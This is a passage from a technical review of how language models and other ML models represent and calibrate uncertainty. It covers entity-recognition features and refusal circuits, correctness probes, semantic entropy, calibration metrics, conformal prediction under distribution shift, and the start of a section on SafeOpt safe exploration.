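The directions *d*ⱼ and the offset *b* are the same for all text. The activation *a*ⱼ(*x*) measures how much of direction *j* is present. Training penalises the number of activations above zero, so that only a few directions are active at once. Each direction with its activation is a feature, which researchers label by looking at the text that activates it.

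A label only describes a correlation. To test whether a feature affects the model's behaviour, researchers steer it by replacing *x* with *x* + α*d*ⱼ and letting the model continue from there. If the output changes as expected from the label, and steering random features by the same amount has no such effect, the model probably uses that direction.

### Known and unknown entities

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for features that distinguish names a model has facts about from names it does not. They studied Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google, using about 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs. They asked the model for attributes such as a player's birthplace or a film's director. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two attributes right, counted it as unknown if the model got them all wrong, and dropped the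 rest.

The researchers scored each feature by how often it was active at the last token of known names minus how often it was active for unknown names. They picked the feature with the highest minimum score across the four entity types, then reversed the subtraction to find an unknown-entity feature in the same way. The known-entity feature was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and the unknown-entity feature on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

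The steering test used 100 questions about unknown entities. Without steering, the chat version of the smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, declined some of them. Adding the unknown-entity feature raised refusals to almost 100% for all four entity types, and it also made the model decline a question about a famous basketball player. Removing that feature's direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals. Adding the known-entity feature reduced refusals only slightly, but it led the model to invent an answer about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player it had declined to discuss without steering. The effects were similar but weaker in two larger models.

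The steering was strong, since the added direction was about twice as long as the list it was added to. One test question was where Leo Barnhorst, a player unknown to the model, was born. Without steering, the model answered Berlin. With α at 400, it replied that it could find no information about him, but at 500 it called him a professional soccer player.

Ferrando and colleagues defined "known" by correct answers rather than frequency, but they read the feature at the last token of the name. Because these models process text from left to right, if a sentence begins with "LeBron James", the activation there is the same whether the rest of the sentence is about his birthplace or his first coach. The feature can therefore indicate that the model tends to do well on questions about James, but not whether it can answer a particular one.

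### The default refusal in Claude

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how such features lead to a refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in 2024. They built an approximate copy of the network from 30 million features, traced which features influenced which on a given prompt, and checked the results by changing those features in the original model.

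Lindsey and colleagues found a group of "can't answer" features that appear to be active by default whenever a user asks the assistant something. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen this group, and features for known entities and known answers suppress it. The model answered basketball when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declined to answer the same question about Michael Batkin because nothing about that name suppressed the default. When the researchers artificially activated the known-answer features in the question about Batkin, the model named an apparently random sport.

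Anthropic calls it counter-intuitive that the model declines to answer by default, because models first learn to continue text plausibly, which rewards guessing. Outside the chat format, the same model wrote that Batkin plays pickleball. Later training for the role of assistant discourages such guesses.

The circuit also suggests how some false answers arise. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep learning researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. It declined to answer the same question about Josh Batson, one of the study's authors. Several of the known-entity and known-answer features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined the Karpathy question too.

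In the Karpathy case, recognising the name seems to have suppressed the model's refusal, even though the model could not name one of his papers. A novelty score fails in the same way in the telephone directory example. It rates an unread entry as familiar because the neighbouring entries are known, although they contain no information about the unread entry's last digit.

But a few examples cannot show how often false answers arise this way. The method gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from those successes. Some interventions also failed. For example, activating the unknown-name features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan.

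### Predicting correctness before the answer

A signal taken from the end of a question can reflect both the person the question is about and what it asks about them. Researchers often look for such a signal with a linear probe, a classifier that computes a weighted sum of the model's internal numbers. They train the probe on questions the model has already answered correctly or incorrectly.

In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained such probes on models' activations after the models had read a question but before they began to answer. They tested three families of open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Probes trained on general trivia also predicted which questions the models would get right in other knowledge datasets, and did so better than the models' stated confidence. Low probe scores also correlated with answers of "I don't know".

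Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues reasonably take this transfer as evidence of something deeper than the quirks of one data set, but it could still reflect familiarity. If questions about famous people and places are easier in every data set, a probe that detected only fame would also transfer.

Ferrando and colleagues also found a feature, active just before the model answers, that separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.73. The feature was also active on ordinary text about undisclosed facts, such as a fire whose cause was still under investigation. This suggests it represents missing information, not just rare names. But the test questions covered both famous and obscure entities, so fame could still explain part of the separation.

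In *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025) tried a method that needs no training. They asked the model whether it could answer a question and calculated the probability of "yes" at many layers and tokens. Their score, internal confidence, is a weighted average of these probabilities, with most of the weight near the last token and the final layer. Across three models, its AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.72 on trivia and from 0.58 to 0.63 on science questions.

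Chen and colleagues did not control for how often a subject appears in training text, and they describe their internal confidence score as useful for "assessing familiarity and reliability". They compared it with a kind of novelty score, the total improbability the model assigns to the question's wording. With their largest model (14 billion parameters), the novelty score did clearly worse than internal confidence on trivia (0.59 against 0.72). Internal confidence therefore reflects more than how unusual the wording is, but it may still reflect how familiar the subject is, since an ordinary sentence can name an obscure person.

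On school mathematics problems, the two scores performed almost equally well, at 0.66 and 0.67. But the novelty score is the question's total improbability, which rises with its length, and a version averaged over the tokens reached only 0.54. The novelty score may have done well mostly because longer problems are harder.

### Transfer to other kinds of question

Chen and colleagues also found that the best place to read the signal depends on the task. For trivia and science questions, it was usually near the last token and in the final layers, but for mathematics it was in lower layers. A single probe is therefore less likely to be able to measure confidence on every kind of question.

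The clearest failure was on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed around common misconceptions. At the last token of the final layer, the probability of "yes" had an AUROC of 0.40 for one model and 0.43 for another, so these models tended to be more confident on the questions they got wrong. Chen and colleagues' full method, which used 100 labelled examples to choose a better layer, reached 0.56 and 0.63. A common misconception is a false answer that many people repeat, so a familiarity signal would likely fail in this way.

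### Comparing equally popular subjects

Comparing right and wrong answers about equally popular subjects directly controls for familiarity. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) come close to this in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* They gave two open models 12,293 sentences to complete, such as one about the city where a person was born, and Llama 3 8B got 3,506 right.

They then divided the errors by how much the model had relied on the subject's name. They blocked the flow of information from the name to the rest of the network and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they called the error associated. For example, a model that strongly connects Barack Obama with Chicago might say he was born there, when he was born in Honolulu. They called the remaining errors, in which the model had guessed without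 relying much on the name, unassociated. Llama made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

Popularity, measured by monthly Wikipedia page views, strongly affected the mix of answers. In the least popular group of subjects, 5% of answers were correct, 1% were associated errors and 94% were unassociated errors. In the most popular group, the figures were 52%, 14% and 34%.

Cheang and colleagues tested how well several signals separated each kind of error from correct answers. The table gives the AUROCs.

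| Signal | Unassociated errors, Llama | Associated errors, Llama | Unassociated errors, Mistral | Associated errors, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe at the name | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Probe just before the answer | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.52 |

The AUROCs for popularity show that associated errors and correct answers involved subjects of about equal popularity, so comparing the two groups roughly holds popularity constant. In this comparison, the probability of the answer is useless for telling errors from correct answers, and the best probe's AUROC for Llama falls from 0.93 to 0.69. That is still better than chance, so the network contains some information about correctness that popularity cannot explain.

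This control is harsher than matching on popularity alone. Cheang and colleagues selected the associated errors because the model relied on the name as heavily as it does for correct answers, so these errors are hard to distinguish from correct answers by design. Even in the most popular group, about 70% of the errors were unassociated, so the best probe's AUROC for ordinary errors about popular subjects would probably be between 0.69 and 0.93.

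The results also show that an overall score proves little. Because 84% of Llama's errors were unassociated, page views alone would have an AUROC of about 0.81 on all the errors, without any access to the model. A confidence signal that scored 0.8 on these questions might therefore be measuring only fame.

Page views are only a rough substitute for frequency in the training text. *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (2025) counts how often short sequences of words occur in the text itself, which is more direct but can miss the same fact stated in different words. The models that Ferrando, Cheang and Chen tested date from 2024 and have between 2 and 14 billion parameters, so much larger recent models may behave differently.

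### Agreement across sampled answers

Another approach is to ask a model the same question several times, with some randomness in how it picks tokens, and see whether the answers agree. The wording may vary even if the meaning does not. Semantic entropy, which Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) describe in *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs*, therefore groups the answers by meaning first:

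$$\mathrm{SE} = -\sum_c p(c)\log_2 p(c)$$

where *p*(*c*) is the probability of an answer with meaning *c*. If ten sampled answers all mean Honolulu, the entropy is 0. If five mean Honolulu and five mean Chicago, it is one bit.

Semantic entropy depends on the question and the answers, unlike a feature read at the name. A model without the relevant fact often gives a different guess each time, which raises the entropy. But entropy may also be high when a question has many correct answers, such as a request for any French city, even though the model can name hundreds.

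In the tests by Chen and colleagues, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.72 on trivia, 0.66 on science and 0.60 on mathematics for the 14-billion-parameter model. The probability of the model's answer did better on all three (0.77, 0.70 and 0.69). Semantic entropy also took more than two minutes per question, while internal confidence took less than half a second.

Agreement among a model's repeated answers is a less reliable sign of knowledge when studies control for frequency. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) sorted factual questions by how often the entities in the question and answer appear together. When they appeared together more often, the models rated themselves as more confident and gave the same answer more often across ten attempts, even when it was wrong. Every error-detection method in the study also got worse, and most were barely better than chance in the group with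 the highest co-occurrence. Cheang and colleagues likewise report that agreement-based methods are poor at detecting errors that come from strong associations. For example, a model that strongly associates Obama with Chicago may name Chicago as his birthplace every time it is asked.

### When familiarity does not explain the error

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested whether familiarity pulls models towards wrong answers, using questions that require a choice between two scientists. It measured each scientist's fame by the length, views and external links of their Wikipedia page. Hallucinations were less common when the wrong candidate was the more famous one, the opposite of what would be expected if models tended to pick the more famous name. One possible explanation is that models know more about famous scientists and can rule them out more easily.

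This result concerns which answer a model gives, while the probes and agreement measures concern how confident it appears, and familiarity can affect these differently. *When the Wrong Key Wins* also argues that frequency explains which facts a model stores, but not why a model that can answer each part of a question separately picks the wrong entity when the parts are combined.

Knowledge can also help a model find errors. *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?* (2025) asked models to reason step by step before judging whether a text contained a hallucination. The models caught a larger share of hallucinations when they knew more about the subject, and the study links this knowledge to the subject's popularity. This seems to conflict with the finding that errors about popular subjects are harder to detect, but the detection methods differ. Reasoning can let a model recall the relevant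 fact and compare it with the claim, whereas a probe or an answer's probability may only reflect the strength of an association.

### Training a model to decline

Developers often train models to decline questions they would get wrong. Cheang and colleagues trained Llama this way on 1,000 errors paired with refusals and 1,000 correct answers left unchanged. When the training errors were unassociated, the model declined 82% of new questions that had led to unassociated errors, but only 28% of those that had led to associated errors. It also declined 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly.

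After training on associated errors instead, the model declined only 33% of new questions that had led to associated errors and 23.5% of those that had led to unassociated errors. It refused fairly reliably only when it had trained on unassociated errors and faced new questions of the same kind. Cheang and colleagues therefore recommend checking answers against outside sources instead of relying on the model's internal state alone.

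## Can miscalibrated uncertainty be detected and corrected?

Miscalibration is detectable given enough labelled examples that the model was not trained on, and a simple rescaling usually corrects it on average. Correcting it for individual inputs is harder, because that requires learning where the model makes large errors. In regions without labels, every correction relies on an assumption that the data there may violate.

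### Measuring calibration

For regression, the basic test is to count how many observed values fall inside the model's intervals. Suppose the kettle owner's model gives a standard deviation of three seconds for every new boiling, but its errors have a standard deviation of six. Its 95% intervals extend 5.9 seconds (1.96 standard deviations) on either side of the prediction but contain only 67% of new readings.

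Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, study networks that imitate slow engineering simulations. Besides coverage, they use z-RMS, the root mean square of the errors after each is divided by the standard deviation the model gave for it. The ideal value is 1. The kettle model's is 2, so its standard deviations are half as large as they should be.

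Intervals can have good coverage and still be too wide to be useful. If the owner boils volumes spread evenly between half a litre and one litre, a model that ignores the volume and always predicts 135 seconds can reach 95% coverage with a margin of about 45 seconds. A calibrated model that uses the volume needs a margin of only 12 seconds. Researchers therefore also report sharpness, the average standard deviation a model gives. A smaller value is better if calibration and accuracy are no worse.

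Miscalibration is hard to detect with a small test set. Intervals with a true coverage of 85%, tested on 20 readings, will miss at most one reading about 18% of the time, and so appear to have at least 95% coverage.

The usual measure of calibration for classifiers is the expected calibration error (ECE). It groups predictions by confidence, compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy, and averages the sizes of the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose a classifier labels 100 scans. It is 95% confident on 60 of them and gets 51 right (85%). It is 70% confident on the other 40 and gets 30 right (75%). The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

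If we put all 100 scans in one group, the average confidence is 85%, the accuracy is 81% and the ECE falls to 0.04, because overconfidence on some scans partly cancels underconfidence on others. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), a study of language models that grade answers, warns that an ECE computed with fixed groups depends on the grouping and can be substantially biased.

An uninformative classifier can also have a perfect ECE. If 10% of scans show a tumour, a classifier that gives every scan a 10% probability is calibrated but useless. The study therefore relies mainly on the log loss and the Brier score. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 or 0). The useless classifier's Brier score is 0.09, while a classifier that always gave the right answer with certainty would score 0.

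### Good coverage on average, bad intervals everywhere

Suppose that, in the lake with a sharp temperature drop at one depth, 90% of the test readings come from the uniform water, where the model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 degrees, and 10% come from the drop, where they have a standard deviation of 1 degree. Because the sensors are evenly spaced, a Gaussian process with fixed hyperparameters predicts nearly the same standard deviation everywhere, say 0.34 degrees.

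| | Share of readings | Model's margin | Correct 95% margin | Actual coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform water | 90% | 0.67 | 0.20 | 100% |
| Sharp drop | 10% | 0.67 | 1.96 | 50% |
| All readings | 100% | 0.67 | | 95% |

Overall coverage is exactly 95%, and the z-RMS is 0.96, but the intervals are more than three times the correct width in the uniform water and about a third of it at the drop.

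Tangsali and colleagues found a similar failure in simulated car crashes. They trained networks on 135 crashes in which the thickness of 33 structural parts varied, and tested them on seven others. One network had a Gaussian process as its output layer. After recalibration, its 95% intervals for movement at 185 points around the driver and passenger contained 93.3% of the simulated values. But in two of the seven crashes, where the structure mostly rebounded, its errors were 3.5 times as large as in the other five, while its estimated uncertainty was the same.

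The test designs were within the range of the training designs, so a novelty score probably would not have flagged those two crashes. Seven crashes are too few to estimate how often this happens, but they show that it can happen even when coverage is near 95%.

### Rescaling with held-out errors

The simplest correction multiplies every standard deviation by one constant. On *n* labelled examples that the model did not train on, let *e*ᵢ be the error and σᵢ the model's standard deviation. The constant is

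$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{e_i^2}{\sigma_i^2}}$$

which is the z-RMS on those examples. For the kettle model, *s* is 2, and doubling the standard deviations gives intervals with the right coverage. Temperature scaling is the equivalent for classifiers. It divides the scores from which a network computes its probabilities by a constant *T*, so a *T* above 1 moves the probabilities closer together.

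The correction can be large. In *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning*, Tonini, Rastegarpour and colleagues (2026) fitted Gaussian processes to a quadratic function that described the unknown part of a simulated system. With a squared exponential kernel, the 95% intervals contained the true value at 34% of test points, and the typical error was 0.23, about five times the average standard deviation. With a Matérn kernel, the intervals covered 74.5% of test points, but the predictions were less accurate and the marginal likelihood was lower. They propose widening the intervals by one factor, chosen so that the widened intervals contain at least 95% of a validation set.

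Multiplying every standard deviation by one constant *s* cannot correct the lake model. The correct standard deviation at the drop is ten times that in the uniform water, but the model gives both the same value, and they stay equal for any *s*. Intervals wide enough for the drop would be ten times too wide in the uniform water. Like the common factor in a Student-t process, *s* leaves the ranking of inputs by uncertainty unchanged. It is estimated from the average size of the errors on held-out data, so it does not reflect where the errors are large.

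Fitting a separate scaling factor for each output helps a little. In Tonini and colleagues' simulation of three connected water tanks, coverage with the squared exponential kernel was 99.6% for one tank and 54.3% for another, so no single factor could suit both. But the ranking of uncertainties within each tank would stay the same.

### Calibrating the two kinds of uncertainty separately

An ensemble of classifiers can misestimate its aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in opposite directions. Each member's probabilities express aleatoric uncertainty, and the disagreement between members expresses epistemic uncertainty. *JUCAL* gives the example of an ensemble with too much regularisation, which usually overestimates aleatoric uncertainty and underestimates epistemic uncertainty. A single temperature can't correct both errors because it raises or lowers both estimates together.

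The method introduced in *JUCAL* uses two constants. If *f*ₘ(*x*) is the list of class scores from member *m*, and *f̄*(*x*) is the members' average, the corrected scores are

$$\frac{\bar f(x) + c_2\,\big(f_m(x)-\bar f(x)\big)}{c_1}$$

The constant *c*₁ is an ordinary temperature, and *c*₂ scales the disagreement between members. The method converts each member's corrected scores to probabilities and averages them. It chooses the constants that give the lowest log loss on labelled calibration data.

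For example, suppose an ensemble has two members and two classes, and a score of *z* for the first class means a probability of 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ). Both members give a score of 1 at a familiar input, and they give 3 and 1 at an unfamiliar one. The averaged probabilities are 73% and 84%, so the ensemble is more confident about the unfamiliar input. With *c*₁ = 0.5 and *c*₂ = 3, the scores become 2 and 2 at the familiar input and 10 and −2 at the unfamiliar one, and the averaged probabilities become 88% and 56%. The correction raises confidence at the familiar input and lowers it at the unfamiliar one, reversing their order, which no single temperature could do.

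*JUCAL* tested this on six text-classification tasks, each with the full training set and with a tenth of it. For ensembles of 50 fine-tuned language models, it gave a lower log loss than either temperature scaling or no calibration in all 12 cases. It improved on the best existing calibration methods by up to 15%, and the label sets needed to include the right answer 99% or 99.9% of the time were up to 20% smaller. Temperature scaling also improved the log loss but rarely the other measures. On most of the data sets, five models calibrated with two constants did better than 50 calibrated with one.

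The calibration and test data in these experiments were random splits of the same data sets, so the results show better uncertainty estimates only for familiar kinds of text. Far from the training data, the method assumes that the ratio of disagreement to error is the same as in the calibration data. Scaling the members' disagreement also has no effect when they all agree on a wrong answer.

### Calibrated forecasts and the wrong data

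Even perfect calibration does not show a user which data to collect. Calibration checks compare forecasts with outcomes, so they cannot test how a model divides its uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts. In Young's example, a model that includes the hidden bit and a model that assumes a fair coin toss both forecast 50% at input 1. They therefore get the same score on every calibration measure, although only the first implies that a label at that input is worth collecting.

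The same limitation applies to the two constants in *JUCAL*, because the log loss depends only on the averaged forecast. The paper offers some indirect evidence for its division of uncertainty into epistemic and aleatoric parts, though it is the kind of validation that Young criticises. With ensembles of 50, the estimated epistemic uncertainty was lower on all six tasks with the full training set than with a tenth of it, while the aleatoric part showed no systematic trend.

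Young argues that a predictor in this position "passes every calibration diagnostic". This holds over many repetitions with a fresh hidden bit each time, and on the available data, which all come from input 0. If someone collected ten labels from input 1 in a single repetition, all ten would be the same, and a fixed forecast of 50% would look badly wrong. But those labels would also have removed the uncertainty, so this check works only once the user has the missing data.

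### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses a quantile of the held-out errors instead of their average size, and does not assume that the errors are Gaussian. *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (2026) describes the common "split" version, in which the predictive model stays fixed during calibration. In regression it works as follows:

1. Train the model on one part of the data.
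2. Use it to predict *n* other labelled examples, the calibration set, and record the absolute errors.
3. Choose an acceptable miss rate α, sort the errors from smallest to largest, and take the one in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it *q*.
4. For each new input, give the interval from *q* below the prediction to *q* above it.

If the kettle owner sets aside 19 readings and wants 95% coverage, *q* is the 19th smallest error (20 × 0.95 = 19), which is the largest. If that error is 14 seconds, every interval is the prediction plus or minus 14 seconds. A new reading falls outside its interval only if its error is larger than all 19. If the new error is equally likely to have any rank among the 20, this happens with probability at most one in 20, however poor the model is.

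This argument requires the calibration examples and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that their joint probability would be the same in any order. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but a reading at 1.5 litres is not exchangeable with the 19 calibration readings if those all come from between half a litre and one litre.

The guarantee is also an average over inputs and calibration sets. With 19 calibration readings, the real coverage is below 89% for about one calibration set in ten. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) includes an example in which the standard deviation of the noise grows from 1 at *x* = 0 to 2 at *x* = 1. With 500 calibration points spread evenly over this range, the method gave a margin of 2.51 everywhere and the intended 90% coverage. That margin covers 98.8% of outcomes at *x* = 0 but only 79% at *x* = 1. When most of the test inputs came from the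 less noisy end, coverage rose to 94.6%, and a margin of 2.13 would have been enough for 90%. A shift towards the noisier end would have lowered coverage.

### Intervals that adapt to the input

Locally adaptive conformal methods divide each error on the calibration data by an estimate *u*(*x*) of how large errors usually are at that input. They take a quantile *q* of these ratios and set the margin at a new input to *q* times *u*(*x*). If the calibration and test data are exchangeable, average coverage is guaranteed even when *u* is a bad estimate.

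How well the intervals adapt depends on the choice of *u*. If *u* is the standard deviation of a Gaussian process with fixed hyperparameters, the procedure again multiplies every standard deviation by one constant, and the lake's sharp drop gets the same margin as the uniform water. If *u* instead comes from a second model trained on the sizes of held-out errors, that model can learn that errors near the drop are about ten times larger. The margins then become roughly 0.2 degrees in the uniform water and 2 degrees near the drop, with 95% coverage in both places.

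Another version trains models to predict a low and a high quantile of the outcome, such as the 5th and 95th percentiles, then moves both limits outwards or inwards by the same amount, chosen on the calibration set. This version also uses the target values to learn where outcomes vary most.

Both versions need enough labels in each kind of region. If no reading comes from the depth of the drop, the second model cannot learn that errors are large there. The conformal step does not detect the gap either, because the calibration set contains no such errors.

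### Predicting the model's errors

A model of error sizes does not distinguish a wrong prediction from a noisy outcome. Direct epistemic uncertainty prediction, which Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *DEUP*, introduced, tries to separate them. It trains a second model to predict the first model's expected loss at each input, then subtracts an estimate of the loss that even the best possible predictor would have. For squared error, the remainder is

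$$\big(f(x)-f^*(x)\big)^2$$

where *f* is the model's prediction and *f*\* is the true average outcome. Suppose the squared error of the kettle owner's model averages 45 at 0.7 litres (in seconds squared), and repeated boilings there have a variance of 36. The remainder is 9, so the model is wrong about the average time by about three seconds. If she has no repeated boilings to estimate the scatter, she can still use the full 45 as an upper limit.

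Lahlou and colleagues call this remainder the excess risk and propose it as the measure of epistemic uncertainty. Unlike posterior variance, it includes errors from misspecification. In their illustration, a Gaussian process is trained on inputs from 0 to 0.5 and from 1.5 to 2. Its standard deviation is far too small in the gap, where the true function falls outside the model's uncertainty band. Refitting with five added points from the gap shrinks the standard deviation to almost zero everywhere and gives no sign that the earlier estimate was wrong. Their method, DEUP, instead uses those five points to learn how the first model's variance relates to its actual errors, and gives larger and more reasonable uncertainty in the gap.

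Excess risk differs from doubt about which function is true. The kettle owner's straight line has a large excess risk at 1.5 litres if she has the version that switches to lower power, and zero if she has the other one. Her readings at smaller volumes fit both versions, so no method can estimate the excess risk from them.

DEUP was designed partly for learners that keep collecting data, where each new point can be used to test the main model before training it. Training on a point usually shrinks the model's error there, so the recorded error becomes out of date. Lahlou and colleagues therefore give the second model additional inputs, primarily the main model's variance and an estimate of the input density. The second model can then learn, for example, that errors are usually large where data are sparse. This makes a novelty score more useful, because past target values determine how much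 error to expect from a given amount of novelty. In a new region without labels, however, the estimate still assumes that novelty and error are related as they were elsewhere.

### Tests under distribution shift

Researchers often cite a 2019 uncertainty benchmark by Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues for the finding that calibration tends to worsen under distribution shift. Recent studies show more precisely which corrections still work under such shift.

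Tangsali and colleagues trained three kinds of model to predict air pressure and friction on a car's surface: a network with a Gaussian process output layer, a network that makes 20 predictions with random parts switched off (Monte Carlo dropout), and an ensemble of five networks. All the training cars were fastbacks, whose roofs slope down to the rear. They fitted one rescaling factor per predicted quantity on 100 other fastbacks, then tested the models on 100 new cars of each of three body styles. The table gives the coverage of 95% intervals before and after rescaling.

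| Model | Fastbacks | Notchbacks | Estate cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process layer | 90.0% → 94.9% | 87.5% → 92.7% | 85.5% → 91.1% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 51.1% → 94.8% | 48.8% → 93.3% | 48.2% → 92.9% |
| Ensemble | 68.1% → 95.4% | 66.2% → 94.7% | 66.6% → 94.7% |

Rescaling on fastbacks therefore helped on the other body styles too, mainly because dropout and the ensemble had been far too confident about every car. The Gaussian process layer had the best coverage before rescaling, but its posterior standard deviation was only about a tenth of the total. Most of the interval's width came from a separate part of the network that had learned from the target values how large the remaining errors were.

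The ensemble's typical pressure error was 35% larger on estate cars than on fastbacks, but its standard deviation for pressure was only 11% larger. The coverage in the table barely differs between the two body styles, but it averages over four predicted quantities and every point on the surface, so it can stay near 95% even when the uncertainty for one quantity grows too slowly. Multiplying the uncertainty by a constant factor cannot correct the pressure mismatch, because the factor scales the uncertainty for both body styles equally.

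The same study found a much larger failure for air flow around wings. The training data covered angles between the wing and the air from about −2.5 to 12.5 degrees, and the test data extended about 2.5 degrees further at each end. With factors fitted inside the training range, the z-RMS outside it was 4.7 for the Gaussian process layer and 2.0 for dropout. Dropout's better result is partly misleading because its predictions were already poor inside the range and had less room to get worse.

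*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that temperature scaling did not help in a test on satellite images. Fitted on clear images and applied to heavily clouded ones, it changed one model's ECE from 0.400 to 0.403. Ensembles helped somewhat, and a Gaussian process output layer roughly halved the overconfidence at similar accuracy. The result probably differs from the car study's because most of the car models' miscalibration was already present on familiar data, where a constant could correct it, while in the satellite images the clouds caused it.

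*Uncertainty Reliability Under Domain Shift* (2026), a study of blood pressure estimates from optical pulse sensors, also found that the benefit of recalibration depended on the data. For dropout networks, recalibration generally helped most on the harder outside data sets, though the benefit did not rise steadily with the size of the shift.

Accounting for input density can improve calibration when a shift in the data makes errors larger. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) tested systems that locate objects in three dimensions. When the sensor data were corrupted, ordinary calibration methods were little better than no calibration, but versions that also used a density estimate consistently did better. These versions also improved the calibration of object labels when the systems moved from streets in Boston to Singapore, using a density adjustment learned from the Boston labels.

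Conformal prediction does not by itself protect against such changes. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested five kidney disease models that gave each patient a set of possible diagnoses, with a target coverage of 90%. Four met the target on patients from the original data set. On a second group of hospital patients, coverage fell to between 21% and 25% for all five, below the 50% expected from picking one of the two diagnoses at random.

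### Corrections without new labels

Some methods use unlabelled inputs from the new setting. *KMM-CP* (2026) explains weighted conformal prediction, which weights each calibration error by how much more common its input is in the new setting than in the old one. In the earlier example, if test inputs moved to the noisy end of the range, errors from that end would count more and the margin would grow. The guarantee then holds again if the weights are correct, the relation between inputs and outcomes has not changed, and the calibration distribution covers every region where new inputs can occur.

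The last condition rules out extrapolation. According to *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026), no method based on calibration data can guarantee coverage at inputs that the calibration distribution never produces. Weighted conformal prediction should then return an infinite interval, because the new input's weight exceeds every weight in the calibration set. With 19 calibration errors of weight 1 and a 95% target, the interval becomes infinite once the new input's weight is above 1. For the kettle at 1.5 litres, an infinite interval is valid but doesn't help to predict the boiling time.

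Other methods avoid infinite intervals by making further assumptions. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, calibrate on new images using labels that the classifier itself assigns. Their lower limits on coverage depend on how accurate the classifier was on the original data and how far the features have shifted. On three standard image data sets, the method recovered part of the lost coverage by giving larger label sets. If the classifier is confidently wrong about the new images, calibration will count its mistakes as correct.

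The gains can still be large when the assumptions roughly hold. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) took classifiers trained on photographs of ordinary objects and tested them on sketches of the same objects. Their ECE was above 55% without correction, and a calibration method designed for changes in the inputs often reduced it to less than 15%. An average gap of 10 or 15 percentage points between confidence and accuracy would still be too large for many uses.

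A change in the relation between inputs and outcomes is harder to detect than a change in the inputs. Suppose limescale builds up in the kettle, and every volume then takes longer to boil. The owner still boils the same volumes, so novelty scores stay low and all the weights stay close to 1. Weighted conformal prediction still returns a finite interval, but its guarantee no longer applies. She can discover the change only by timing the kettle again.

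## What happens when safe exploration relies on these estimates?

Safe exploration means searching for good settings of a system without trying a dangerous one. Most methods use a model's uncertainty estimates to decide which settings are safe, so an overconfident model can cause accidents. The estimates matter most just outside the region already sampled, where they depend heavily on the hyperparameters.

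For example, an engineer might want to tune how strongly a drone's controller corrects a tilt. The input is the strength of the correction, and the target value is a stability score from a short test flight. If the score is below zero, the drone may crash. She knows the factory setting is safe and wants to find the best setting without crashing the drone. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation, which uses a model to choose each new test, could pick any setting.

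### How SafeOpt chooses its tests

The best-known method for this problem is SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015. Researchers have used it and its variants to tune robots and deep brain stimulation. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) describes the algorithm in detail and examines its safety.

The user supplies a list of candidate settings, a safety threshold *h*, at least one setting known to be safe, and a limit *L* on how steeply the target function can change (a Lipschitz bound). A Gaussian process gives a mean μ and a standard deviation σ at every setting. The confidence interval runs from μ − βσ to μ + βσ, where β is the confidence factor. SafeOpt then repeats these steps:

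1. Calculate the interval at every setting and keep only the part that overlaps with all earlier intervals there.
2. Add a new setting to the safe set if its distance *d* from some safe setting is small enough. The lower limit at the safe setting, minus *L* times *d*, must be at least *h*.
3. Find the safe settings that could be the best one, because their upper limits are at least as high as the highest lower limit.
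4. Find the safe settings that could expand the safe set. These are the ones where a result at the upper limit would make some new setting safe.
5. Of the settings found in steps 3 and 4, test the one with the widest interval and update the model.

A variant popular in robotics omits the slope limit and treats a setting as safe if the lower limit there is at least *h*. In both versions, the algorithm tests only safe settings if the true function never falls below the lower limits, but otherwise it may test an unsafe setting without warning.

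### The safe distance from one reading

We can calculate how far the simpler version would move from a single test. Suppose the drone scores 1 at the factory setting, *x* = 0, and the threshold is 0. The readings contain no noise, the kernel is the squared exponential with amplitude 1, and β is 2. At a distance of *d* lengthscales, the correlation with the reading is *r* = exp(−*d*²/2), so the mean is *r* and the standard deviation is √(1 − *r*²). The lower limit is at least zero if

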